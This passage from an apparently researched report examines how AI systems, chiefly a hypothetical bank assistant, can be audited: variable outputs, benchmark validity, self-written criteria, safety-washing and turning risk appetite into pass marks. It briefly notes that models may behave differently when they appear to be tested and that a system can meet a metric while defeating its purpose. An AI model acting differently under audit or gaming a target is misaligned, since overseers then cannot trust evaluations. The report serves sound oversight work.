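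SOC 2 has no common pass mark either, but its auditors usually have promises they can test. Only 34.5% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed produced a pass, a fail or a similar category. Governments have not filled this gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI risks, beginning with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

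### Auditors, reviewers and reports

Accountants can use ISAE 3000 for AI systems too, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough when a system may answer the same question in two ways. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by KPMG staff, names this as something a future AI standard should settle. For the most capable models the rules are even thinner. No standard exists for what a rigorous audit of them involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

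Evaluators have proposed some rules for themselves, all of them voluntary. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control over their findings and refuse any payment that depends on the result. It also wants them to be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. This would help readers, because a disagreement between two competent evaluators often shows where the evidence is weak.

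Auditors can now earn qualifications in AI, but in most countries anyone can sell an AI audit without them. Research papers are often vague about who the auditor is. In the review by Davis and colleagues, developers had a role in 46.6% of the documents and auditors in 44.8%. Most documents that used the word "auditor" did not state the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.

It is also unclear how much an AI auditor needs to know. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few audit firms could staff such a team, and accountants audit banks without a counterpart for every trader. But Chiodo is right that an auditor who has never trained a model will find it hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

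Whether anyone reviews an AI auditor's work depends mostly on the auditor's profession. A CPA firm has peer review and an accredited certifier has an accreditation body, but a consultancy or research group may have nobody reviewing its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) still calls for an "auditor of auditors". Peer reviewers would also need new skills. They can see from the files whether an auditor copied sample sizes from another client, but they may not notice that the auditor's test questions were also in the model's training data.

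AI auditors vary widely, and so do the reports on their work. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers' own reports on new models often left out the methods that outside evaluators had used, and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Secrecy was already common in 2022. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that when 43 auditors were asked that year for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some kind of documentation and four to results. Several of the others said their contracts with clients prevented them from sharing a link.

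*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving readers enough information to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. However, a bank comparing two suppliers' reports also needs the same information under the same headings, as it would have in two SOC 2 reports.

### Why the usual IT tests don't carry over

Professional bodies could fix some of these gaps by agreeing on rules. Others have technical causes.

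**Outputs vary between runs.** Two test changes were enough for the hosting company's release software because it always treats the same input the same way. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random from several likely ones. If two customers write "there's a payment here I didn't make", one might reach a human while the other gets an explanation of how to read a bank statement.

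Suppose a bank's AI assistant mishandles a particular fraud report one time in ten. A single test will miss the problem 90% of the time, and three tests in a row will all pass 73% of the time. The bank can reduce the randomness, but customers will still report fraud in thousands of different ways. In ordinary software, the auditor can read the code to see which inputs the program treats alike. A language model has no such readable rule, so a good answer to one wording is only weak evidence of how it will answer another. The auditor has to test many wordings, repeat each test, and report a failure rate with a margin of error.

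**The system changes after the audit.** Last year's test result goes out of date more easily for the assistant than for an ordinary automated control. Even if the developer doesn't change the model, the bank may edit the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or add to the documents in which the assistant looks up its answers. Criminals may also invent a new scam that customers describe in unfamiliar words.

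Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A manager who wants to reduce the fraud desk's workload might add "try to solve the problem before transferring the customer" to the AI system's prompt. That sentence could invalidate the audit's conclusion, and a change process built for program code may not catch it.

Auditors need good records to find out what has changed, but Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data and models as slow and optional. Systems that keep learning while people use them are even harder to audit. An auditor who tested Microsoft's chatbot Tay on the morning of its release in 2016 might have found nothing wrong, but Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter and was posting racist messages within 24 hours.

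**A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests.** Suppose the developer of the bank's model reports a score of 96% on a benchmark called "customer protection". If the benchmark is multiple-choice, the score shows that the model can pick "transfer the fraud report" as the right answer, but not that it will transfer one twenty messages into a conversation with an upset customer. The score could also be high because the questions, and in effect their answers, were in the training data.

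Evidence in IT audits more often shows directly whether a requirement was met. For example, if a change must be approved before release, the approval record is direct evidence of whether it was. With AI, someone first has to argue that the test measures the property being audited. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and plan for test questions leaking into training data. Even Anthropic, which has a lot of practice building evaluations, acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that good ones are hard to build and that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

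Some audits test the wrong thing. Davis and colleagues cite a study that claimed to audit AI systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only the models. Its figures may be correct, but they leave out what happens between the model's output and the doctor's decision.

**Different firms supply the parts.** Suppose the bank buys a translation service so that its assistant can handle Spanish. A customer writes about "un cargo que no reconozco", a charge they don't recognise. "Cargo" can also mean a job or position, so the service translates the phrase as "a position I don't recognise" and the assistant replies with a link to the bank's vacancies. The translation service may have excellent scores on general text, and the assistant may handle English fraud reports perfectly, so only a test of the whole chain would reveal the problem.

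Davis and colleagues distinguish three places where such failures occur: between the components of one system, between a system and the people or organisation using it, and between two AI systems, where auditors have made the least progress. Under 30% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, and those that did usually examined the developer's model and the customer's product separately. The two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem across both.

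The auditor's limited access makes this worse. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading models can only send messages and read the answers, as ordinary users do. An auditor hired by the bank would probably have no right to inspect the developer's training data or its plans for the next update.

The bank also depends on its supplier in ways that testing the AI's answers would not reveal. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An IT auditor would recognise this as an ordinary supplier risk and ask about a backup, so existing IT auditing methods work well here.

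**Testing can affect the result.** Models can behave differently depending on who appears to be asking, so good behaviour in an audit may not carry over to everyday use.

### Whether time will close the gap

Some auditors think AI auditing is simply young and that they can start with their existing methods. Compact illustrates this view with a fictional lender whose AI system scores loan applicants. For each of three criteria (fairness, reliability and security), the auditor checks one of the lender's controls and runs a direct test. To assess fairness, for example, the auditor looks for a written policy on bias and compares approval rates between groups.

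The reliability test is a standard IT audit technique called reperformance. The auditor reruns old applications through the system and checks that it produces the same scores and decisions as before. Compact also recommends recalculating a sample by hand using the lender's rules and thresholds.

Reperformance should work well for a scoring model that always gives the same applicant the same score, but it tests consistency more than correctness. The auditor can confirm by hand that a score of 640 falls below a cut-off of 650, but a complex model has no simple formula for checking whether the applicant deserved 640. Reperformance is even less useful for the bank's assistant, because its answers can differ in wording and both be right, or be identical and both be wrong.

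Critics also object that nobody can guarantee what an AI system will do next. Compact argues that auditors don't have to, and should report only whether the system met the criteria when they tested it and disclose what they couldn't see. SOC 2 auditors don't guarantee future performance either, but customers read their reports because they expect the controls to keep working. An AI audit can support that expectation only if it also covers changes to the model, prompt and data. Compact's argument is therefore sound as long as the auditor also tests the process for making those changes and the report names the version tested.

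A better argument for using IT methods is that companies can put ordinary controls around an unpredictable model. The bank could add a "report a payment" button that always bypasses the model and connects the customer to a human. An auditor can test that button like any other software. It won't help customers who type their complaint instead, so the bank might also have staff read 200 conversations a week to look for fraud reports the model missed.

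The auditor can easily check that staff did the reading. But to judge whether the control works, the auditor has to know how many missed reports the staff overlooked, which requires a reliable way to recognise a missed report. Auditing the controls therefore reduces the measurement problem but doesn't remove it.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that professional assurance standards already provide the structure for AI auditing, which now needs the right content. BABL AI and KPMG both sell AI audits, so both have a commercial reason to say that auditors can begin now. They are probably right about the structure, because requiring suitable criteria makes as much sense for AI as for anything else. But the missing content includes measurements that researchers are still working out, and BABL AI concedes that the existing standards are not sufficient without more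 work.

Others want the measurement research to come first. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by the Brookings Institution and Carnegie Mellon University. It concludes that many current evaluation methods are ill-suited to agents that act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals, and that a research plan for measurement is critical to governing them. An agent might, for example, spend a week renegotiating the bank's supplier contracts. That task has no answer key, two good agents might approach it quite differently, and a mistake made on Monday may do no damage until Friday.

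A poor audit could also be worse than none. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to AI audit standards can be actively harmful. A weak audit can do harm by giving false reassurance. If it persuades a bank to move people off its fraud desk, customers will be worse off than if the bank had recognized that it didn't know how well its AI system worked.

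The usual reply is that companies are using these systems now, and imperfect audits have already found serious faults. Verma and colleagues describe a 2018 study that tested commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo. IBM's software misclassified about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men, and IBM then improved it. In the Netherlands, outside auditors examined the student finance agency's system for choosing whom to check for fraud. With access to the agency's data, they found that the system indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

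Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) agree that practice is limited and that static benchmarks reveal little about real-world performance. But they argue for starting more rigorous evaluation now, because they think existing public law provides the authority and framework for it.

Both of Verma's examples were relatively easy to audit. Each photo had a correct label, and the Dutch agency used simple rules based on a student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. These examples are good evidence that auditors should examine similar systems now, but much weaker evidence that anyone could audit a week of contract negotiations.

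Brundage and colleagues take a position in between. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers and want companies to begin with the lowest, which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons, and recommend research and pilot projects to change that. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing, but acknowledging these limits makes them more credible.

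Some of these gaps will probably last longer than others. Other professions have already worked out how to license people, review their files and agree on a form of report, so AI auditors mainly need time, money and someone with the authority to require these things. Progress in measurement is harder to predict, because it depends on research and on what the reader wants to know. The bank could measure its hand-over rate this month, since anyone can read a conversation and see whether a human took over. Measuring whether the assistant gives good advice to a customer who is falling into debt would be much harder, because two experienced debt advisers might read the same conversation and disagree.

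## Why organisations write their own criteria

Suppose a bank decides that its AI assistant must hand over 90% of fraud reports to a human within two replies. The bank may have chosen this figure itself because nobody had published a better one, or because it had already measured 91%. The audit report could look the same in both cases, but a target deserves less trust if the bank picked it because it had already reached it.

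### Five explanations and how to test them

A self-built framework is a set of criteria that an organisation or audit firm writes for itself, either from scratch or by adapting published standards. There are at least five plausible reasons to write one, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No published standard fits | Firms drop their own criteria soon after a usable standard appears |
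| The right criteria depend on the use | Two banks have similar criteria for fraud reports, but each has different ones for loans, even after a general standard appears |
| Standards and laws tell firms to define their own | Firms that adopt a standard still write criteria, mainly where its text leaves a blank |
| Full certification costs too much | Small firms write their own more often than large ones, and switch when certification gets cheaper |
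| Firms prefer tests they can pass | Firms set limits just below results they already have, seldom fail, and avoid a stricter standard even when it is cheap and fits |

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same bank. It may write its own target because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to, and then choose an easy one. High prices could explain why a bank skips ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but not why it writes its own criteria, because it would have to set its own limits even with a certificate.

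A good way to test why firms write their own criteria would be to watch what they do when a usable standard appears. Suppose a banking association published a target of 90% for fraud reports in every language. A bank whose assistant already reached 96% would probably adopt it whatever its original motives. The response of a bank at 82% would reveal more. If it had written its own criteria only because nothing better existed, it would adopt the target and report that it had missed it. If it claimed instead that its customers were too unusual for a common target, an auditor should be suspicious, though the bank might be right.

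An auditor can also check the dates on the bank's documents. If the bank approved its target in January and first measured the hand-over rate in March, it probably didn't fit the target to the result. If it measured first, it may have needed to learn what was achievable, but it should then be able to explain why 90% is good enough for its customers.

### What auditors say about motives and ambiguity

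Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), one of the largest interview studies of AI auditors. They had contacted 100 people, partly through their own networks, and everyone who took part worked in the private sector. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five had internal auditors. The interviews ended in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the publication of ISO/IEC 42001, so they are a better guide to early AI auditing than to current practice.

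Most interviewees said regulation led companies to seek an audit. They mentioned the EU AI Act most often, although it was still a proposal. Reputation came next. Some clients wanted an audit after a public outcry, while others started out of fear of the media or regulators and then realised they didn't want to use bad models anyway.

Reputation also mattered in the Netherlands. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed three professionals at one Big Four accounting firm who had each worked on about three AI engagements. The interviewees said their clients mainly wanted to reassure stakeholders and avoid embarrassing incidents.

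A bank that fears a scandal has a reason to choose criteria strict enough to catch a problem before a journalist does, but one that wants something to show its critics has a reason to choose criteria it will pass. It isn't possible to tell from the interviews which reason is stronger, partly because most interviewees sell audits or related services and would be unlikely to describe their clients' tests as easy.

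In 2022, auditors complained most often about ambiguity. Clients asked for an expert opinion on what a law required, and one American auditor's answer was, in effect, "I don't know, regulators don't know". Auditors lacked standard tests even for bias, one of the subjects they worked on most. A Canadian internal auditor had planned to define fairness, measure it and classify models as fair or unfair, but gave up after reading about the subject. According to Schiff and colleagues, auditors often responded by creating their own frameworks, software and report templates.

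Regulators have since answered some of these questions, as New York City did with its formula for measuring bias in hiring software. But as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules still leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. This supports the view that laws and standards themselves lead organisations to write their own criteria.

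### The narrow focus on bias, privacy and explainability

The audits that Schiff and colleagues heard about focused on bias, privacy and explainability (how well people can understand why a system gave a particular answer). The researchers attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risks. Auditors also spent most of their time with technical and governance teams, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. At the bank, such an audit might compare the assistant's answers in English and Spanish without checking whether the fraud desk has enough staff at night.

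This narrow focus is a reason to doubt that firms write their own criteria mainly because each use needs different ones. If that were the main reason, audits for an insurer and a hospital should cover quite different subjects. The interviews suggest that auditors used different tools and methods but covered much the same subjects. This is weak evidence, because the study did not systematically compare audits of different uses.

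### What happened after standards appeared

Auditors soon began to borrow from published documents. Accounting Today's *Auditors find ways to examine AI despite lack of framework* quotes people from EY, Deloitte, Schellman, PKF O'Connor Davies and the AICPA, among others. The article has no date, but it describes the EU AI Act as still in progress, so it is probably from about 2023. Several practitioners recommended COSO's risk management framework and NIST's framework for AI, and others mentioned ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance. The Big Four also had their own frameworks for responsible AI. The journalist quoted large firms and professional bodies, so the article reveals little about small ones, but it shows that auditors had started auditing AI before they had an official standard.

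The AICPA's Amy Pawlicki objected that these were imperfect substitutes. She said they weren't specific to accountants, and that audits would be less consistent because none of them was authoritative.

There is little sign that self-built criteria have become rarer since ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, which suggests that the lack of a standard was not the only reason for them. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice* (Doong and Ramli, 2025) reports on a 90-minute discussion with six senior internal audit managers in Malaysia. Only one of them, from a financial services company, already had AI in the scope of internal audit. This manager said that the frameworks from ISACA, NIST and ISO were good baselines but all needed customising for the industry.

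In September 2026, Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* still advised audit teams to develop their own framework, because published ones rarely cover everything a team needs. Gartner sells advice to such teams, and six managers are too few to represent the profession, but both sources support the same conclusion.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both let organisations set their own limits. In a survey of more than 400 risk and compliance professionals, 49% of organisations were aligning with the NIST framework (AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025)). This suggests that many firms will use a published document when one is available. But because both documents leave the limits to the organisation, their use doesn't show whether firms would also accept a pass mark set by someone else.

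New York City comes closer to a fair test because it gave employers a ready-made formula, yet Wright and colleagues found that few published audits. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some employers may have fallen outside the law or been deterred by the cost or the risk of lawsuits, but a usable formula was clearly not enough to get many of them to publish audits.

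The Dutch auditors disagreed about what they wanted from a common framework. One hoped for a framework that everybody would accept, with instructions as concrete as those IT auditors follow on how many transactions to sample. A colleague wanted room for interpretation, because an auditor has to judge how much bias is tolerable in each case. A new standard would therefore probably replace some self-built criteria and leave others in place.

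### Shortages of money and skills

Internal audit teams are short of money and people. In the survey behind the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18% of 373 internal audit leaders in North America said their teams had shrunk in 2025, up from 11% the year before.

Many internal audit leaders also lack confidence in their teams' ability to audit AI. In AuditBoard's *Internal Audit Profession Must Embrace AI* (2025), only 28% of 213 internal audit leaders worldwide thought their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Gartner's figures for 2026 are that 34% of audit leaders feel confident in their ability to address AI governance, although 83% call it a priority. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures don't show that confidence has grown. AuditBoard sells audit software and Gartner sells advice, so both benefit when auditors feel unprepared.

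The 2025 survey of audit leaders also found that 63% of organisations had no formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. Auditors in those organisations can't look up the amount of risk that management will accept, so they have to ask or work it out themselves.

None of these figures shows that firms write their own criteria to save money, and doing it well isn't cheap. The Malaysian manager from financial services said the company's own audit programme had taken years to build. Another manager's company had planned to audit its AI with help from a Big Four firm, but postponed the work after the firm admitted it wasn't confident about auditing AI. A company in that position may only be able to audit its AI against a short list of its own questions.

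### Do firms choose tests they can pass?

The evidence that organisations choose easy tests is indirect, because few people would admit it to an interviewer. Schiff and colleagues found that when a fairer model was less accurate, the auditors left the final choice of model and threshold to the client who had requested the audit. That may be reasonable, because the client has to deal with the consequences, but it lets the client decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

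Clients also tried to influence the results afterwards. One of the Dutch auditors said some clients responded to a weakness in the findings by calling it less relevant to them. The auditors typically kept the point in the report but gave it a lower priority. When Sewandono asked the city of Amsterdam to cooperate on a trial audit, the city wanted some control over which findings the thesis would publish, so the trial got no further than a list of questions.

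Many companies would also struggle with a demanding audit. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 6% of audit partners described AI governance at their largest client as advanced, while 46% called it early-stage and essentially reactive. Clients in the second group have a motive to avoid strict criteria, but they also have a legitimate reason to start with simple ones.

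So far, the best-supported explanation is that standards and laws leave firms to set their own limits, which anyone can confirm by reading the texts. Firms may well set those limits in their own favour, but nobody has measured how often they do. Proving that firms prefer easy tests would require data on how often they fail audits against their own criteria, and companies seldom publish those results.

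### How a self-built framework comes together

Most self-built frameworks are largely borrowed. Gartner suggests using NIST to identify risks, ISO/IEC 42001 for controls, ISACA's guidance for audit methods, COSO to connect AI with the company's other risks, and COBIT to fit it into the management of IT. The Chartered IIA, the British and Irish institute for internal auditors, picks out individual parts of COBIT in *Auditing artificial intelligence* (last reviewed in February 2024), including a practice on traceability that an auditor can use to check whether the records explain the AI's decisions. The global IIA now also offers ready-made questionnaires for managers, audit committees and boards to go with its AI framework, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026).

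The team then links each borrowed part to one of the company's own policies and rewrites it as something an auditor can check. Part of the bank's framework might look like this:

| Source | Borrowed idea | Bank policy | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Evaluate fairness and document the results | Fair treatment of customers | The compliance team compares hand-over rates in English and Spanish every month |
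| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define how to verify and validate an AI system | Software testing | Staff rerun a fixed set of test conversations before every change of model |
| COSO | Give each risk an owner | Risk register | The head of the fraud desk owns the risk of missed fraud reports |
| COBIT | Keep traceable records | Record-keeping | The logs contain every message and the version of the model and prompt behind each reply |

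All four criteria are sensible, but the bank could meet them even if its assistant missed half the fraud reports. None of the combined documents sets a limit, so the bank still has to add the 90% limit itself.

Audit firms assemble criteria for their clients in much the same way. The Dutch auditors first agree with the client on the relevant laws and risks. They then collect questions on those subjects from several frameworks, adapt them to the industry if necessary, and ask the client for evidence on each one. One auditor admitted that the process wasn't very structured, saying they take the elements of the frameworks and "just shove them together".

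Lam and colleagues were more systematic when they prepared to audit companies under New York City's law. They derived their criteria from the text of the law and from their own experience of testing for bias and assessing risks. That experience is valuable, but outsiders can't look it up as they can the law.

Combining documents also produces long lists. Sewandono merged 14 frameworks into one list of questions under seven themes. The accountability theme alone has 43 questions, including whether the organisation has defined its risk tolerance. Few auditors have time for the whole list, so they have to shorten it, and which questions they drop matters as much as which frameworks they use.

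Sewandono tested one way of cutting down the questions, using Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system as the case. Twenty people at the site ranked the seven themes by importance, and the final questions covered privacy, transparency and fairness. Those are sensible priorities for people thinking about the cameras above them. But the final questions left out technical robustness, so an audit based on them might not detect that the system had undercounted a dangerously large crowd.

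### The case for self-built criteria

Defenders of the practice argue first that criteria have to fit the organisation. Gartner says the choice of framework matters less than how well it reflects a company's AI systems, risks and objectives. For example, a bank that trains its own model has to watch for errors in its data and training, while one that rents a model has to watch for unexpected changes when the supplier updates it. A single checklist covering both would waste each bank's time on questions meant for the other.

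The Chartered IIA tells internal auditors that they can't wait for certainty, though it also warns them against giving false assurance. Brundage and colleagues note that standards often lag behind innovation, and want AI audit frameworks to be more adaptive than the rules for financial audits. One auditor in the 2022 interviews returned to some clients and found that the previous year's metrics no longer suited their systems.

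Finally, organisations write their own criteria to find out what works. Schiff and colleagues think it is too early to call the practice a failure, and see auditors as translators who turn vague rules into something a company can apply. One of the Dutch auditors went further and suggested that the profession could push regulators to take a position by developing its own framework first.

The argument from learning is good as long as auditors share what they learn. In the 2022 interviews, however, almost all reports were for internal readers. An audit firm that keeps its criteria and results secret may get better at auditing, but other firms will have to repeat its mistakes.

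### Safety-washing

The main objection to self-built criteria is that they make safety-washing easy. A company safety-washes when it uses an undemanding assessment to look more careful than it is. (Researchers also speak of "ethics-washing".) For example, the bank could truthfully announce that its assistant had met all 30 criteria in an independent audit, without mentioning that it had written the criteria and that none of them covered missed fraud reports.

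Doong and Ramli describe a milder version they call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the forms that outsiders expect without changing much of what it does. Some of the Malaysian companies had discussed AI risks or recorded them in a register but had not audited them.

Citing well-known frameworks can add to the impression of rigour. One of the managers valued ISACA, NIST and ISO partly because they helped the company "defend our approach" to its outside auditor. The same manager had spent years building an audit programme, so wanting to look good doesn't rule out serious work. A company that describes its work as "based on NIST and ISO" may still have left out parts of those frameworks, and readers have reason to ask which.

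Critics also argue that organisations shouldn't choose the criteria they are judged by. Hiring an outside auditor only partly solves this problem. Many of the external auditors in the 2022 interviews combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work from the same clients, and some doubted that what they did was "true" auditing. Davis and colleagues likewise consider the research they reviewed closer to evaluation than to formal auditing, because the criteria kept shifting and most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor.

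Published criteria can fail too. Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for meeting it. The bank's assistant could reach the 90% target by transferring every customer to the fraud desk, including those who only wanted the opening hours, but fraud victims would then wait longer. The researchers recommend combining standard evidence with professional judgement. An auditor who noticed the overloaded fraud desk would then report it even though the bank had met its target.

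A standard can also be too weak from the start. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compares five public audit reports with a published standard for auditing probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It finds many gaps between what the standard was meant to achieve and the audits it allowed. The standard used vague language and left key concepts undefined. The paper also warns that designing a standard to suit its users' existing practices can make it less effective, and recommends involving people other than those users in writing it.

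The bank could follow the same advice by showing its own criterion, the 90% target, to a consumer group and its supervisor before the first test. They could then ask what happens to the other 10%.

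## How to turn risk appetite into audit criteria

A 90% hand-over target for fraud reports means accepting some harm from the other 10%. If the board has decided how much harm the bank will accept, staff can work out the hand-over rate from that limit. Otherwise, the 90% target is arbitrary, and an auditor learns very little by confirming that the assistant reached it.

### Appetite, capacity and tolerance

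*Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) gives COSO's definitions of three related terms. Risk appetite is the amount of risk, in broad terms, that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of value. Risk capacity is the amount it can support. Risk tolerance is the variation it will accept in meeting a specific objective, ideally measured in the same units as the objective.

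Suppose the bank could survive $300 million in fraud losses (its capacity) but is willing to lose only $5 million (its appetite). Its tolerance might be a 10% limit on the share of fraud reports that the assistant fails to hand over within two replies, which staff can measure every month.

Some organisations have a risk appetite close to their risk capacity. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that developed a new vehicle and would have gone out of business without a government order for it. They don't object, because the board had debated the risk and investors knew about it. They think no single appetite is right for every organisation, but each board should review its organisation's appetite and staff should be able to apply it.

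ISO's *Risk management* (2022), a vocabulary of general risk terms, defines appetite in much the same way, as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. It defines tolerance as a readiness to bear the risk that remains after the organisation has treated it. COSO's version is more useful for an audit because it leads to a number.

### From a list of harms to a limit

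The bank could get from its appetite to an audit criterion in six steps.

| Step | Who does it | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| List the harms | The team that runs the assistant, with compliance staff and some customers | A customer reports a stolen card, nobody blocks it, and the thief keeps spending |
| Apply the legal minimums | Compliance staff and lawyers | Staff investigate every reported payment, even if the assistant missed the report |
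| State the appetite | Management proposes it and the board agrees | At most 200 customers a year lose more money because the assistant missed their report |
| Convert it into a limit | Management, with risk specialists | The assistant hands over at least 90% of reports within two replies |
| Choose a test and a sample | Risk specialists for the bank's own tests, the auditor for the audit | Two people independently label a random sample of real conversations |
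| Fix the response to a breach | Management, with the board's agreement | Below 90%, fix it within 30 days; below 85%, send all payment questions to humans |

The list of harms should start from what can happen to people, because one that starts from the technology tends to fill up with technical terms like "hallucination" and "drift". It should also include harms that cost the bank nothing, and harms from the opposite error, such as longer waits when the assistant transfers too many customers.

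**Legal minimums** limit what the board can choose. In the US, for example, Regulation E requires banks to investigate unauthorised electronic payments that customers report, so the board cannot decide to ignore one report in ten. The 90% can only be a limit on how quickly the assistant passes reports on. The bank needs another way to find the remaining 10%, such as having staff read the previous day's other conversations about payments each morning.

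COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) has the board review, challenge and concur with the risk appetite that management proposes. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, gives the board a more formal role. It advises that boards "should approve and review" a statement of appetite and tolerance for operational risk, according to O'Reilly's *Risk Appetite*.

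The risk managers' association GARP (2025) recommends writing a simple qualitative statement for each critical risk. That is a reasonable start, but an auditor can't test a statement such as "we have a low appetite for harm to customers". Rittenberg and Martens quote a more precise one, in which a company accepts at most a 10% probability of losing more than a set amount in pursuit of an objective.

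Auditors will often find no risk appetite statement. In a 2011 survey that Rittenberg and Martens cite, fewer than half of the respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating risk appetite. That survey was not about AI, but AuditBoard's 2025 survey of audit leaders suggests a similar gap for AI.

Suppose the assistant receives 20,000 fraud reports a year, and the bank's records show that one in ten customers whose report it misses loses more money before reaching a human. If the board accepts 200 such customers a year, the assistant can miss 2,000 reports, or 10%, and must catch the other 90%. An auditor can check this justification for the 90% figure. The weakest part is probably the one-in-ten estimate. If the true rate is one in four, 500 customers would lose more money when the assistant misses 2,000 reports.

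A good limit also covers the cases that miss the main target. In an example from Rittenberg and Martens, a health organisation aims to treat all emergency patients within two hours and critically ill ones within 15 minutes. It accepts that 5% of the time, patients whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four hours. The bank could similarly add that its staff must find every missed report by the end of the next working day.

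For the test, the bank has to decide which conversations to sample, what counts as a missed report, how confident it wants to be in the result, and whether an unclear result counts as a pass or a fail.

Companies can decide in advance how staff should respond to a bad result. One financial company in the COSO paper says its loan losses should not exceed 0.25% of its portfolio and expects significant action if they pass 0.28%. The gap lets managers deal with a small overrun without calling an emergency meeting. A wood products manufacturer aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet but lets production staff accept up to 1.5 flaws if the cheaper wood saves at least 10%.

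### Why the auditor should not set the appetite

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards separate assessing evaluation criteria from deciding how much risk to take. Standard 13.4, on evaluation criteria, requires internal auditors to assess whether the board and senior management have established adequate criteria for the activity under review. Auditors must use those criteria if they are adequate, and otherwise must identify appropriate ones through discussion with the board or senior management.

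Accepting harm to customers in exchange for a cheaper service is a business decision, and the board has to answer for it. An auditor who made that decision would be less independent. An outside auditor would also have a financial reason to propose a lenient limit on harm, since clients would be tempted to hire whichever firm proposed the most lenient one.

At the bank, the auditor can still ask whether the list of harms leaves out an obvious one, whether anyone has evidence for the one-in-ten figure, and whether the limit breaks a law. If the board has declared a "very low" appetite for harm to customers but management's limit lets the assistant miss 2,000 reports a year, the auditor should report the contradiction. An outside auditor must also apply the suitability test and can refuse the work.

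When management accepts more risk than the board's appetite allows, Standard 11.5 requires the head of internal audit to discuss it with senior management and, if that fails, take it to the board. The head of internal audit is not responsible for resolving the risk.

If a lenient limit matches the board's risk appetite, the auditor has no reason to fail the system. The auditor can still state the consequences in figures, which are more useful to a consumer group or a supervisor than a "pass" alone. For example, the auditor can report that up to 200 customers a year could lose money while the assistant stays within its limit.

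### One system, two verdicts

Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to decide 200,000 claims a year. Each error costs the insurer $400, mostly in staff time to reopen the claim. Firm A's board accepts $400,000 a year in losses from errors, while firm B's accepts $80,000. The error limit follows from these figures:

> Error limit = accepted yearly loss ÷ (decisions per year × cost per error)

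An auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 6 errors, a rate of 0.2%. The true rate could be higher, so the auditor calculates an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.39%. If the true rate were that high, a sample of 3,000 would contain 6 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted yearly loss | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Errors this allows per year | 1,000 | 200 |
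| Error limit | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Upper 95% limit from the test | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Neither auditor has made a mistake. The system and the evidence are the same, and only the boards' willingness to lose money differs.

The verdict at firm B also depends on the rule for passing. In the table, a system passes only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below the limit. Under the opposite rule, a system fails only if the test shows, with the same confidence, that its error rate is above the limit. The same system would then pass at firm B too, because if its error rate were exactly 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would still contain six or more errors about 8% of the time. Firms should write down which rule they use. When errors can hurt people, the stricter rule makes more sense, because under the other one a firm could pass almost any system by testing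 very little.

### How many decisions to test

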